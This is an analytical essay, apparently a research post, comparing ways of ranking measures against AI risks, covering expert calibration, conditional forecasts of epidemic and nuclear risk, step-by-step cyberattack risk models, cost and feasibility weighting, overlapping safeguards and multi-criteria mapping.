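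The oyster solution carries over rather well to AI. A panel of AI experts could answer test questions about the same kind of measure in another technology, such as incident reporting in aviation, and about other measures for AI, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from giving weapons advice. But an AI specialist may do badly on the aviation questions just because they know little about aviation, and Hanea and Nane concede that nobody yet knows how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects.

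Experts' estimates of what would have happened under different conditions are harder to test than their estimates of what did happen, as the Great Lakes study shows. Its seed questions asked about fish catches, angling and water costs in 2006, before the official figures came out. Some of its target questions asked what the same quantities would have been if the St Lawrence Seaway had never let in ships carrying foreign species. The damage estimate needed these hypothetical figures too, but the seeds tested only how well the experts could estimate the actual ones. Similarly, a question about the number of AI incidents next year can show who understands AI incidents, but not who knows how many a new law would prevent. Seed questions about the observed effects of earlier measures come closer to testing that, and they also use the same format as the targets. Hanea and Nane insist on a matching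 format because, in a couple of studies, the experts who were better at one kind of estimate tended to be worse at another.

Experts' calibration can also worsen as they forecast further ahead. Cooke and Goossens report that Dutch weather forecasters were much better calibrated up to 12 hours ahead than beyond that, even with constant feedback and good models. An expert who does well on next month's safeguard test has much less reason to be well calibrated about what a law will achieve by 2030.

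Colson and Cooke do not think the method suits every question. Their ideal target is a quantity that scientists could measure in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. Following Morgan, they warn that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. The effect of a safeguard on a fixed set of attacks resembles the toxicity example. The effect of a licensing law depends on what companies, regulators and criminals do, so possibly nobody has a tested ability to predict it. Past uses of the method cannot settle the matter either, because researchers later learned the true answers to the target questions in only two of 45 earlier studies and in none of the 33.

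Recent work on AI risk mostly doesn't weight experts by performance. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses simple calibration exercises only to prepare experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) checks whether experts' answers are coherent, and warns that all of them might be far from the truth. One expert's estimate of a quantity with AI help was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to quantify such risks, and concludes that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on.

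Published AI benchmarks would supply plenty of questions for testing experts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and had panels of language models estimate it from the other agents' results. Human experts could take the same test. However, such questions would test how well experts judge what AI can do, rather than which measures would stop it.

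Adding seed questions helps less when their answers are correlated. A surprisingly capable new model might beat expectations on ten benchmarks at once, and a well-calibrated expert would then miss ten questions because of one surprise. In Calleo's simulations with strongly related seed questions, calibrated experts scored below the 0.05 cutoff 14% of the time with ten questions and 68% of the time with a hundred, when the correct rate is 5%. In three real social-science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones. Forum polls have the same limit, because adding respondents helps less when they share the same errors. The organiser should therefore draw seed questions from several subjects instead of adding more from one benchmark.

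The test can also give a low score to an expert whose errors would not affect a ranking. If someone underestimates every measure by the same proportion, most of the true values will fall above their middle number, as with the expert who scored 0.003 in the table, but they may still put the measures in exactly the right order. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models, which can produce very different estimates of expected damage and still identify the same intervention as best. Seed questions about differences would be fairer, such as how many more attacks one safeguard stopped than another.

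Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for up to 35 targets, in a workshop of a day or more. Ten measures and 15 seeds would require 75 numbers from each expert, three per question, which is feasible. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that using more seed questions gives a better measure of each expert but takes more of their time.

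Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on checkable questions as a necessary condition, so they would disqualify an estimator that fails but treat a pass as only weak evidence of accuracy on the real target. When the seed questions only partly resemble the targets, using the scores this way seems better than splitting the weight 65 to 35. An organiser could exclude the experts who fail badly on several kinds of seed question, weight the others equally, and publish the ranking of the measures with and without the excluded experts.

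## The case for forecasting the risk with and without each measure

An organiser can also ask forecasters to estimate the probability of a defined harm by a given date, first if nobody adopts a measure and then if the measure is in force. This replaces the question of how effective the measure is. The two estimates are *conditional forecasts*, meaning probabilities that assume a stated condition holds. The organiser repeats the second question for every measure and ranks the measures by how much each one lowers the probability.

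Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, did this for nuclear war. They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 *superforecasters*, generalists with an accurate record in forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. A month later, nearly all of them estimated how six policies would change that risk. The table gives the median estimated cut in risk for the two favourite policies and for all six together.

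| Policy | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A secure communications network between leaders of nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| Reviews by those states of how they might use a weapon by accident or mistake | 20% | 10% |
| All six policies | 50% | 42% |

Unlike an agreement scale, these figures show that even the experts' favourite leaves three-quarters of the risk in place.

Numbers also mean the same thing to everyone. Williams and colleagues write that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success and described this to President Kennedy as "a fair chance". Kennedy reportedly took this to mean that the odds were good. People can misunderstand a survey answer such as "fairly effective" in the same way.

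Because every forecast concerns the same event, a funder can compare measures as different as a safeguard on AI models and a stockpile of vaccines. If the measures address different harms, the funder should compare how many percentage points of risk each one removes, since halving a 0.2% risk removes 0.1 points, while cutting a 5% risk by a tenth removes 0.5.

The method is much more work for respondents than an ordinary survey. The median participant in the nuclear study spent nine hours on its two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation, compared with 11 minutes for Schuett's survey. The organiser also has to define the harm, the date and what counts as having the measure in force.

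### An epidemic in 2028

The best-known application to AI is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

The experts then had to assume that language models had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and their median forecast rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that two sets of measures were in place. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, describes the measures. First, developers keep the most capable models proprietary, so that nobody can download them, and protect them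 against jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Second, major economies require companies that make custom DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders for suspicious requests.

These three medians allow two readings of how well the measures work:

$$\frac{1.25-0.4}{1.25} = 68\% \qquad\qquad \frac{1.25-0.4}{1.25-0.3} = 89\%$$

The measures remove 68% of the total risk, or 89% of the increase that comes with the new ability. Someone choosing between these measures and better laboratory safety needs the first figure, because both options affect the total. The second is closer to what a regulator needs to decide whether safeguards offset the risk a model adds.

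The second figure is less reliable than it looks because screening would also stop people who don't use AI. Part of the drop may therefore come from the original 0.3% rather than from the increase. In principle, a measure could reduce the risk by more than 100% of the increase.

The 0.3% also includes the chance that AI gains the new ability in time, because the experts gave it without assuming either outcome. If they put that chance at 10%, the risk without the ability would have to be about 0.19% for the weighted average to be 0.3%. The ability would then increase the risk by 1.06 percentage points, and the measures would remove 80% of that increase. An organiser can avoid this ambiguity by asking for the risk assuming that AI does not gain the ability.

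The 0.4% forecast assumes both sets of measures are in place, so it doesn't show which set reduces the risk more. The result would be the same if each set cut the risk by about 43%, or if one cut it by 68% and the other did nothing. The institute charts results for each set alone but states a figure only for the combination.

### Two medians and three experts

Subtracting one median from another gives only a rough idea of the effect the experts expect, because the median forecast may come from a different expert each time. These three invented experts have the same medians as the real panel.

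| Expert | Risk without measures | Risk with measures | Drop in points | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 50% |
| Second | 1.25% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Third | 5% | 0.4% | 4.6 | 92% |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 | 50% |

The two median risks differ by 0.85 points, or 68%, but the median expert expects a drop of only 0.1 points, or 50%. The real panel's answers may be much more consistent than this, but the medians alone don't show whether they are.

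Calculating each person's change first and then taking the median, as the nuclear study did, avoids this problem. Means do not have the problem, since the difference between two means always equals the mean of the individual changes. In the table, though, the mean drop of 1.6 points comes almost entirely from the third expert.

### Splitting the harm into steps

Few people have a feel for the yearly chance of an epidemic or a major cyberattack. A *quantitative risk model* breaks the harm into smaller quantities that specialists can estimate. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which uses cyberattacks as its main example, the expected harm in a year is roughly

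$$N \times a \times (p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_k) \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of attackers, *a* is the number of attempts each makes per year, and *D* is the damage from a successful attack. Each *p* is the chance of getting through one step of the attack, given success at the earlier steps.

The modellers first estimate every term for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying on past incidents where they can. To estimate AI's effect, they choose a benchmark for each term and rank its tasks by difficulty. They then ask experts, for example, how likely a criminal group is to get through a step if it has full access to a model and a given task is the hardest that model can reliably solve. The experts answer for about five levels of difficulty, using the IDEA protocol. Finally, a computer combines the terms in thousands of random draws, each from a single expert's estimates, to give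 a range for the total.

One such model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of attack.

A measure changes one or more terms in the model, and the structure of the attack determines how much this changes the overall risk. Suppose an attacker can enter a company's network by deceiving an employee, which works 40% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 30% of the time. If the attacker tries both and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%. Staff training that halves the chance of deceiving an employee, from 40% to 20%, lowers this to 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%, a relative reduction of only about 24%. If the attacker must then spread through the network, a measure that halves the chance of spreading halves the overall risk.

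The most valuable step to target is therefore one that attackers can't avoid and rarely complete. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* identifies such a step for malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. The main obstacle to building them is finding flaws in widely used software that give an attacker extensive control without anyone clicking on anything. A measure that finds and repairs such flaws before attackers find them would probably rank high.

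*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemics that a single attacker or a very small group causes on purpose. The model has six terms: the number of people of each relevant type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could overcome practical obstacles such as screening and the police, the share who would try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. In one scenario, AI coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning, and there are no new safeguards. The number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly risk rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. Most of the additional people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try than biologists with doctorates.

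In the model, a measure's value can also depend on what else happens. Righetti starts from about 2,000 expected deaths a year. If 10% of science and engineering graduates could make a virus, instead of 1%, the figure would stay below 10,000. If instead one graduate in a million tried each year, about 33 times the rate Righetti starts with, it would stay below 33,000. If both happened, it would exceed 100,000. A measure that kept the laboratory work as hard as it is now would then prevent at least 67,000 expected deaths a year, compared with fewer than 8,000 if only the share of graduates able to make a virus had risen.

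The cyberattack method treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. It could therefore underrate a safeguard that also discourages people from trying.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the cyberattack models, guessed that asking security experts directly for the yearly damage would give a better estimate than combining estimates of each step. The modellers' own caveats partly support this. They accept that a list of steps will miss some routes to the harm, which experts might allow for when they judge the total. They also warn that experts may picture different mechanisms when they estimate narrow steps, in which case the combined figures would not describe a coherent attack.

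*Quantitative AI risk assessment* replies that the first estimates will probably be imperfect, but that a model invites specific disagreements, which lead to better estimates. In a small test of whether experts notice wrong steps, the modellers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three. One reviewer doesn't prove much, but it is hard to see how anyone could spot a similar error in a single estimate of total damage.

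Estimating the steps seems worthwhile for ranking measures, even if a direct estimate of the total is more accurate, because the steps show where each measure acts. The two can also be combined. Righetti had six experts and five superforecasters fill in the model, showed them what their answers implied, and let them give a different final estimate if they didn't believe the result, which several did.

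### Very small probabilities

The obvious weakness of all these forecasts is that nobody has much practice with probabilities as small as 0.3%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts a similar question about 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and another quarter were at or above 1%, which is 200 times as high. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports similarly extreme disagreement, which it attributes mostly to real disputes about how escalation works, such as which pathways are most likely. It counts exposing those disputes as a benefit of forecasting.

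Experience won't show which forecasters are right either, because a decade without the event is likely whether the yearly risk is 0.4% or 1.25%. If the measure isn't adopted, nobody can score the forecast made on the assumption that it would be.

Disagreement about the size of the risk affects a ranking of measures less than it affects the forecasts, because halving one of the *p* terms halves the expected harm whatever the other terms are. Two experts can therefore differ by a factor of 200 about the risk and still agree on the order of the measures, though not on whether any of them is worth paying for.

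Organisers can also score the parts of the forecast that resolve soon. Parry and colleagues scored their respondents on 12 questions with known answers, mostly to see whether people who accurately predicted the results of a laboratory trial of novices held different views about epidemics. The 15 most accurate respondents had given a median risk estimate of 0.18%, not far below the median of 0.3% for all respondents. This makes it a little less likely that the overall median just reflects bad forecasting, though the 12 questions did not test anyone's judgement of a measure.

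### When the condition carries news

A conditional forecast gives the chance of the harm in worlds where the measure exists, while a policymaker wants to know what would happen if they introduced it. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* describes this as the difference between observing something and doing it. The two answers differ whenever forecasters can learn something about the world from the measure's adoption.

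Suppose there are two possible worlds, one calm and one dangerous, and a law would halve the risk in both. Governments are much more likely to pass the law in the dangerous world.

| | Calm world | Dangerous world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the real world | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the law passes | 10% | 60% |
| Risk without the law | 0.2% | 2% |
| Risk with the law | 0.1% | 1% |

There is an 8% chance that the world is calm and the law passes, and a 12% chance that the world is dangerous and the law passes. If the law passes, the chance that the world is dangerous rises from 20% to 60%, and the risk is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.1%, or 0.64%. If the law fails, the chance of a dangerous world falls to 10%, and the risk is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 0.38%. A forecaster who makes no mistakes will therefore report a higher risk with the law than without it, and a ranking based on these forecasts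 would treat the law as harmful even though it halves the risk in both worlds.

The bias can also make a measure look more effective than it is. The nuclear experts gave the communications network only a 15% chance of adoption. If every nuclear-armed state joined, those states would probably already be on better terms, so some of the 25% cut may reflect friendlier relations instead of the network, though the medians do not show how much.

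Prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, have the same problem. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* points out that even perfectly accurate conditional probabilities would not show what causes what. Choosing at random whether to adopt the measure would solve this, because the choice would then give no information about other conditions that affect the outcome, but governments are unlikely to make arms control decisions at random.

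A survey can ask people to imagine that a lottery decides whether a measure is adopted. The question might read: "Assume that a random draw, unrelated to current events, brings this law into force on 1 January. What is the risk?" The organiser should also hold constant anything else that is likely to influence both adoption and harm. Williams and colleagues' biology study did some of this by having experts assume the same AI ability with and without the measures, so they could not take adoption as a sign that AI had become more dangerous. An expert might still have reasoned that governments that require screening are also better at containing outbreaks.

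### A test that fell early

The biology panel also forecast the yearly risk if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in laboratory experiments. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

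Taken literally, the panel's own forecasts then implied a risk of about 1.5%. Yet the respondents Parry and colleagues surveyed after that result still gave a median of 0.3%. They were a different group, perhaps more sceptical from the start, and their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised their answer if anything. People may also revise their forecasts less than they said they would, or the test result may have meant less than the panel had assumed. The experts' forecast rose because they took a high score as a sign of what else AI could do, not as a cause of epidemics, and a model can score well on the test without being much help to a beginner in the lab.

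The timing error does not affect the estimate that the measures would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, because that estimate assumes a different ability already exists. But the error suggests that such abilities may arrive sooner than the panel thought, which matters to anyone comparing these measures with measures against other dangers. If there is a 5% chance that half of non-experts can synthesise influenza by 2028, the measures would lower overall risk in that year by about 0.04 percentage points, or about 0.43 points if the chance is 50%, ignoring any effect they have without that ability. An organiser who asks for the chance of each condition separately can update that number when a new model comes out, without surveying everyone about the measures again.

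## What measures should be ranked by: effect, feasibility, cost or contribution to a package

Even an accurate forecast of how much a measure would lower a risk does not show whether anyone will adopt it, what it would cost or how much it would add to the measures already in place. People who rank measures disagree about whether to consider these factors at all.

Some rankings deliberately leave out feasibility. The LessWrong user who listed ways to avert an AI catastrophe put off the question of difficulty, and Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume that measures would be adopted and enforced. The argument for this is that political obstacles can vanish after a single accident, and that they depend partly on what people believe works. If experts mark a measure down because they think no parliament would pass it, parliaments may never hear that it is the most effective one available,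 which makes them less likely to pass it.

Judging a measure's effect also takes different knowledge from judging its feasibility. A biologist may know how many dangerous DNA orders a screening rule would catch, but know no more than anyone else about how a senator will vote. When one rating covers both effect and feasibility, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the measure would do little or that it lacks political support.

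The opposing view is that a ranking should account for feasibility, because it is meant to help someone decide and a measure has no effect unless it is adopted. Suppose a licensing law for AI developers would cut a risk by 40% but has a 5% chance of adoption, while an incident-reporting rule would cut it by 10% and has a 60% chance. Multiplying effect by chance of adoption gives an expected cut of 2% for the law and 6% for the rule, so the rule ranks higher. The law would need a 15% chance of adoption to match it.

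But which chance of passing to use depends on who is asking. A government with a safe majority can pass either measure, so both chances are close to 100% and the law is four times as good. A campaign group should ask how much its own work would change the chance. If a year of campaigning would raise the law's chance from 5% to 12%, or the rule's from 60% to 70%, campaigning for the law does more good, even though the law will probably still fail.

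| Who is ranking | Licensing law | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| A government that can pass either | 40 points | 10 points |
| An observer predicting which will help more | 2 points | 6 points |
| A campaign group choosing where to spend a year | 2.8 points | 1 point |

All three rows use the same estimates of effect, which is a good reason to ask experts for the effect and the chance of adoption separately and let the decision-maker multiply them. Harmful side effects should also be multiplied by the chance of adoption. A licensing law, for example, might entrench the largest companies, but only if it passes. The campaign's costs should be subtracted after the multiplication, because the group pays them whether or not the law passes.

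Cost can change the order again. Saeri and colleagues cite the risk-management standard ISO 31000 as advising organisations to rank risks by probability and impact, then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. That can waste money. If $10 million could cut a risk that causes 100 deaths a year by 1%, or one that causes 20 by 25%, spending it on the smaller risk would prevent five deaths a year instead of one.

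Most organisers who want to rank measures by more than their effect combine effect with another criterion. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) looks for strategies against AI-enabled biological threats that do well on both feasibility and impact, and O'Brien and colleagues multiplied importance by tractability. A combined score is convenient, but a powerful measure that is hard to carry out can get the same middling score as a weak one that is easy.

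### Two top tens for AI security

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) presents two lists instead of one. Its authors come from Irregular (a company that tests the security of AI systems), RAND and several other organisations. It covers how to protect AI systems from theft and attack, contain AI agents that might do harm, and defend against AI-enabled hacking.

More than 20 experts took part. Interviews with five of them helped the researchers draw up about 60 possible projects, and a workshop of 14 people from industry, government and civil society added more, for a total of 68. The workshop participants rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts then estimated the effort each would take, counting difficulty and coordination as well as money, and two researchers searched for groups already working on it. The formula for cost-effectiveness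 was

$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

The last term shares the credit. If three groups are already at work on a project, a fourth gets a quarter of its value.

The table shows eight of the projects. The last column divides importance by cost-effectiveness, which recovers the bottom half of the formula.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
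|---|---|---|---|
| US strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI | 46.89 | 0.18 | about 260 |
| Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 | about 330 |
| Confidential computing (hardware that shields a model while it runs) | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,000 |
| Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Risk-management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | 39 |
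| Specifications for top-level red teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 | 14 |
| Recommendations for responding to AI security incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Online hub of security guidance and training | 8.75 | 2.29 | 4 |

The hub ranks first for cost-effectiveness although it has the lowest importance score of the 20 projects whose scores Gekker and colleagues publish. A small team could build it by collecting existing guidance on a website. A deterrence strategy needs the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and at least four departments to agree on how the United States would respond to a theft, and confidential computing depends on unfinished research. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response rank highest for cost-effectiveness, while the most important projects tend to require governments,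 large institutions or deep technical research.

Importance varies about fivefold among the eight projects, while the last column varies about five-hundredfold. The importance ratings therefore have little influence on the cost-effectiveness list, which mostly ranks projects by how easy and neglected they are. That suits a newcomer with a small budget, but it would be a bad guide for the White House, one of the few places where anyone can write a deterrence strategy.

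Scoring whole projects also hides cheap first steps. Gekker and colleagues suggest that independent researchers could begin the deterrence work by setting out how responses should differ between, for example, theft of a model and sabotage of a data centre. This first step might be very cost-effective even if the full strategy is not.

The order within the importance list is less reliable than the contrast between the lists. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match how the scoring guide described each level. One 5 therefore counts as much as ten 4s. The deterrence strategy's score of 46.89 must come from nine ratings (four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2). If one of the 5s had been a 4, the score would have been 36.89 and the strategy would have dropped from first place to seventh. All 11 people who rated confidential computing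 gave it a 4 or a 5, and it would beat the deterrence strategy on a plain average of the original ratings, by about 4.4 to 4.0. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

Only auditing protocols made the top ten on the raw scores for both importance, where they came eighth, and cost-effectiveness, where they came second. This arguably makes them the best all-round candidate, but they are missing from the published cost-effectiveness list, which Gekker and colleagues rearranged after merging some overlapping projects. That list includes government background checks for AI company staff, which came eleventh on the raw scores.

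Irregular helped design the method and sells audits and red teaming, so it stands to gain from these results. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Audits also did well in the surveys by Schuett's team and by Uuk and colleagues, which is some reassurance.

### Measures that overlap

All of these scores treat each measure as if it stood alone, but governments and companies adopt several at once.

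If measure A stops 60 of 100 attempts to misuse an AI model, B stops 50 and C stops 30, the ranking by individual effect is A, B, C. But if B only stops attempts that A would have stopped anyway, and C only stops attempts that get past A, then adding B to A still stops 60 attempts, while adding C stops 90.

| Measures in place | Attempts stopped |
|---|---|
| A | 60 |
| B | 50 |
| C | 30 |
| A and B | 60 |
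| B and C | 80 |
| A and C | 90 |
| A, B and C | 90 |

A funder who pays for A and B, the top two on the list, gets 60, while one who pays for A and C gets 90. Whether B is better than C depends on what is already in place. Without A, B is worth 50 and C is worth 30. Once A is in force, B adds nothing and C still adds 30.

If the measures had worked independently, the individual scores would have led to the right answer. B would have stopped half of the attempts that A let through, so A and B together would have stopped 80 attempts, while A and C would have stopped 72. The ranking can therefore be right, but nobody can tell from the ranking alone whether it is.

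B could also be worth including as a backup. It adds 50 if A fails completely and nothing otherwise, while C adds 30 either way. B is therefore the better partner for A only if A is more than 60% likely to fail, and someone who thinks that probably should not have ranked A first.

In engineering, *defence in depth* means using several layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the idea to seven AI safety techniques and examines how far they share seven ways of failing. If every technique failed under the same conditions, adding layers would give no extra protection. Experts who rate the techniques one by one are not asked about this overlap.

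The opposite mistake is to overlook measures that need each other. Suppose that compulsory audits alone would cut a risk by 5%, and that the power to block a model's release alone would cut it by 2%. Together they might cut it by 40%, because the regulator could act on what the audits found. A ranking of single measures would put both near the bottom. The AI security agenda contains a milder case. Gekker and colleagues describe technical standards there as requirements that companies can meet and auditors can check, so standards and auditing protocols are probably each worth less without the other, but they are scored separately.

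It is impossible to ask experts about every package, because there are more than eight million ways to choose ten measures from the 27 in the survey by Uuk and colleagues. They asked experts for the ten best measures in combination, which left each expert to search through the possible packages in their head.

An organiser could instead build a package one measure at a time. The experts rate all 27 measures, then rate how much each of the other 26 would add if the top-rated one were already in force, and so on. A package of three takes 78 ratings (27 + 26 + 25), fewer than the 108 combinations of measure and risk in the original survey. This method would reveal the problem with B. It would miss the audits and the blocking power, because neither would be rated highest without the other, so the organiser should also ask the experts to name any measures that only work together.

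### Mapping instead of ranking

Some researchers think the exercise should not produce a single list. In their view, people disagree about measures partly because they want different things, and an average hides that. Stirling's *"Opening up" and "closing down"* (2008) contrasts appraisals that widen the range of choices people consider with appraisals that narrow it to one recommendation. Stirling also developed *multi-criteria mapping*, which dates from 1997 according to the STEPS Centre's *Multicriteria Mapping*.

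The method takes each participant through an interview in five steps, which Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, describe:

1. Choose the options. Everyone appraises a few core options, and each person may add others.
2. Define the criteria. Participants can also name principles, which rule an option out however well it does otherwise.
3. Score every option on every criterion twice, once for how well it might do and once for how badly.
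4. Give each criterion a weight.
5. Look at the resulting ranking and go back to change anything that seems wrong.

An option's overall score is the sum of its scores on the criteria, each multiplied by that criterion's weight. With *S* for the score of option *i* on criterion *c* and *W* for the weight,

$$R_i = \sum_c S_{ic}\,W_c$$

The analyst calculates this for the pessimistic and the optimistic scores, so each option gets a range. In this invented example, a participant scores the licensing law and the reporting rule from 0 to 100 on two criteria.

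| | Effect | Freedom from side effects | Total, weights 70/30 | Total, weights 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing law | 80 to 90 | 10 to 30 | 59 to 72 | 31 to 48 |
| Reporting rule | 30 to 50 | 80 to 90 | 45 to 62 | 65 to 78 |

Someone who cares mostly about effect would rank the law first, but not with certainty, because the rule's highest score is above the law's lowest. Someone who cares mostly about side effects would rank the rule first, with no overlap between the two ranges of scores. These two people could agree on every score and still rank the measures differently, so more evidence about the measures might not resolve their disagreement.

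Coburn and colleagues say the method aims to explore how the picture changes with the point of view, "not to prescribe a particular 'best choice'". They advise against giving participants a starting list of criteria, which might steer them, and treat participants' reasons as at least as important as the numbers. This makes the method slow. Scoring alone takes 60 to 90 minutes, and the manual suggests no more than six core options for non-specialist participants.

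### What happened to geoengineering

*'Opening up' geoengineering appraisal* (Bellamy, Chilvers and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to geoengineering, deliberate, large-scale intervention in the Earth's climate. Earlier appraisals had mostly compared geoengineering proposals only with each other, on technical criteria such as efficacy, feasibility and cost. Stratospheric aerosol injection, which would cool the Earth with reflective particles high in the atmosphere, had often done best in those appraisals.

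Bellamy and colleagues asked the broader question of how to respond to climate change. They chose 12 participants with contrasting jobs and views, including a volcanologist, a charity manager and a government scientific adviser. The seven core options were aerosol injection, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, biochar (charcoal that stores carbon in soil), offshore wind, voluntary low-carbon living, a new carbon market and business as usual. Together, the participants came up with 61 criteria, from speed of effect to who would own and control the technology.

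The 12 participants' rankings differed, but geoengineering usually came below offshore wind, low-carbon living and the carbon market. A manager at an engineering institution reversed this order and ruled out voluntary low-carbon living as unfeasible. Among the geoengineering proposals, biochar and air capture at their best often ranked above aerosol injection, which did about as badly as business as usual. Four participants ruled out aerosol injection on principle, while others thought every option needed exploring.

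Participants disagreed about aerosol injection because they defined efficacy and cost differently. Those who defined efficacy as lowering the temperature gave the option very high marks, and one called it "alarmingly easy". Those who defined efficacy as reducing greenhouse gases gave it very low marks, because the particles don't remove carbon dioxide and the oceans keep acidifying. The volcanologist put the cost of delivering the particles at around a billion dollars and found this "terrifyingly good value for money", but the option did poorly when participants included compensation for regions that suffered side effects and the expense of never being able to stop.

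An organiser who ranks measures by effect still has to decide which effect. An AI audit might be good at preventing accidents but bad at preventing deliberate misuse, and each expert asked about "reducing AI risk" could judge it on either one without saying which.

The study does not show that aerosol injection is a bad idea. Bellamy and colleagues changed the options, the criteria and the kinds of people at once, so it is unclear which change lowered its position. They also chose the 12 people for their variety, so the four refusals do not show how common that view is.

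The freedom the method gives participants also has a drawback. Seven of them added nine options of their own, and five of those nine ranked above everything else their proposer had appraised. These five may really have been better ideas, but someone who chooses the options, criteria, scores and weights can reach almost any ranking, and being able to adjust the result until it feels right makes this easier.

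### Someone still has to choose

An obvious objection to multi-criteria mapping is that a minister given 12 rankings must still decide how to spend one budget. *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology?* (2009) reports Stirling's answer that choosing among the options then becomes a clearer matter of democratic accountability. Experts explain what follows from each set of values, and elected officials choose the values and answer for that choice.

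This is right about who should set the weights, but too optimistic about what officials do with a map. A minister who has 12 rankings can pick the one that matches a decision already made and call it expert advice. A single published list at least makes the top item awkward to ignore, but the organisers have set its weights, often without noticing, for example by using a formula in which effort counts for far more than importance.

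A map can also narrow the choice without agreement on weights. Business as usual was almost always the worst of the core options, whatever the participant cared about, so a government could have dropped it without settling the other disputes. Bellamy and colleagues also published a combined ranking, with bars showing the most extreme individual scores. For many of the core options the bars cover nearly the whole scale, so the combined order is a poor guide for a minister.

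For AI measures, a reasonable compromise is to publish estimates of effect, chance of adoption, cost and side effects in separate columns, along with any overlaps between measures that the experts know of. A government, a company and a campaign group could then each rank the measures from the same table. Researchers could test whether they would make better decisions that way.

Forecasts of adoption would be the quickest part to check, because a bill passes or fails within a few years. With enough forecasts like the one the nuclear experts gave for the communications network, researchers could compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as the share of similar proposals that succeeded. If the experts did no better than the rule, their guesses about politics would only add noise to a ranking, and organisers would do better to ask them only about effects. Estimates of effort could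 be checked in the same way as people finish the projects on the AI security lists.

To test the criteria against each other, researchers would need a field where the effects of measures were later studied, such as road safety, and ratings of effect, feasibility and cost made before those results came in. They could then allocate the same hypothetical budget by each criterion and estimate how many injuries each allocation would have prevented. Measures a country never adopted would be hard to score, because they have no results unless another country tried them. If ranking by effect alone picked many of these, it would do badly in the comparison, although some of them might have been adopted if more people had argued for them.

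Researchers could compare a map with a list by randomly assigning officials to see the evidence from such a case in one form or the other, then checking which group chose the measures that later proved better. This would show whether the extra detail helps people or overwhelms them, though it would not settle disputes about values. Four of Bellamy and colleagues' 12 participants said the complexity was difficult to engage with, despite being specialists and stakeholders with hours of guidance.

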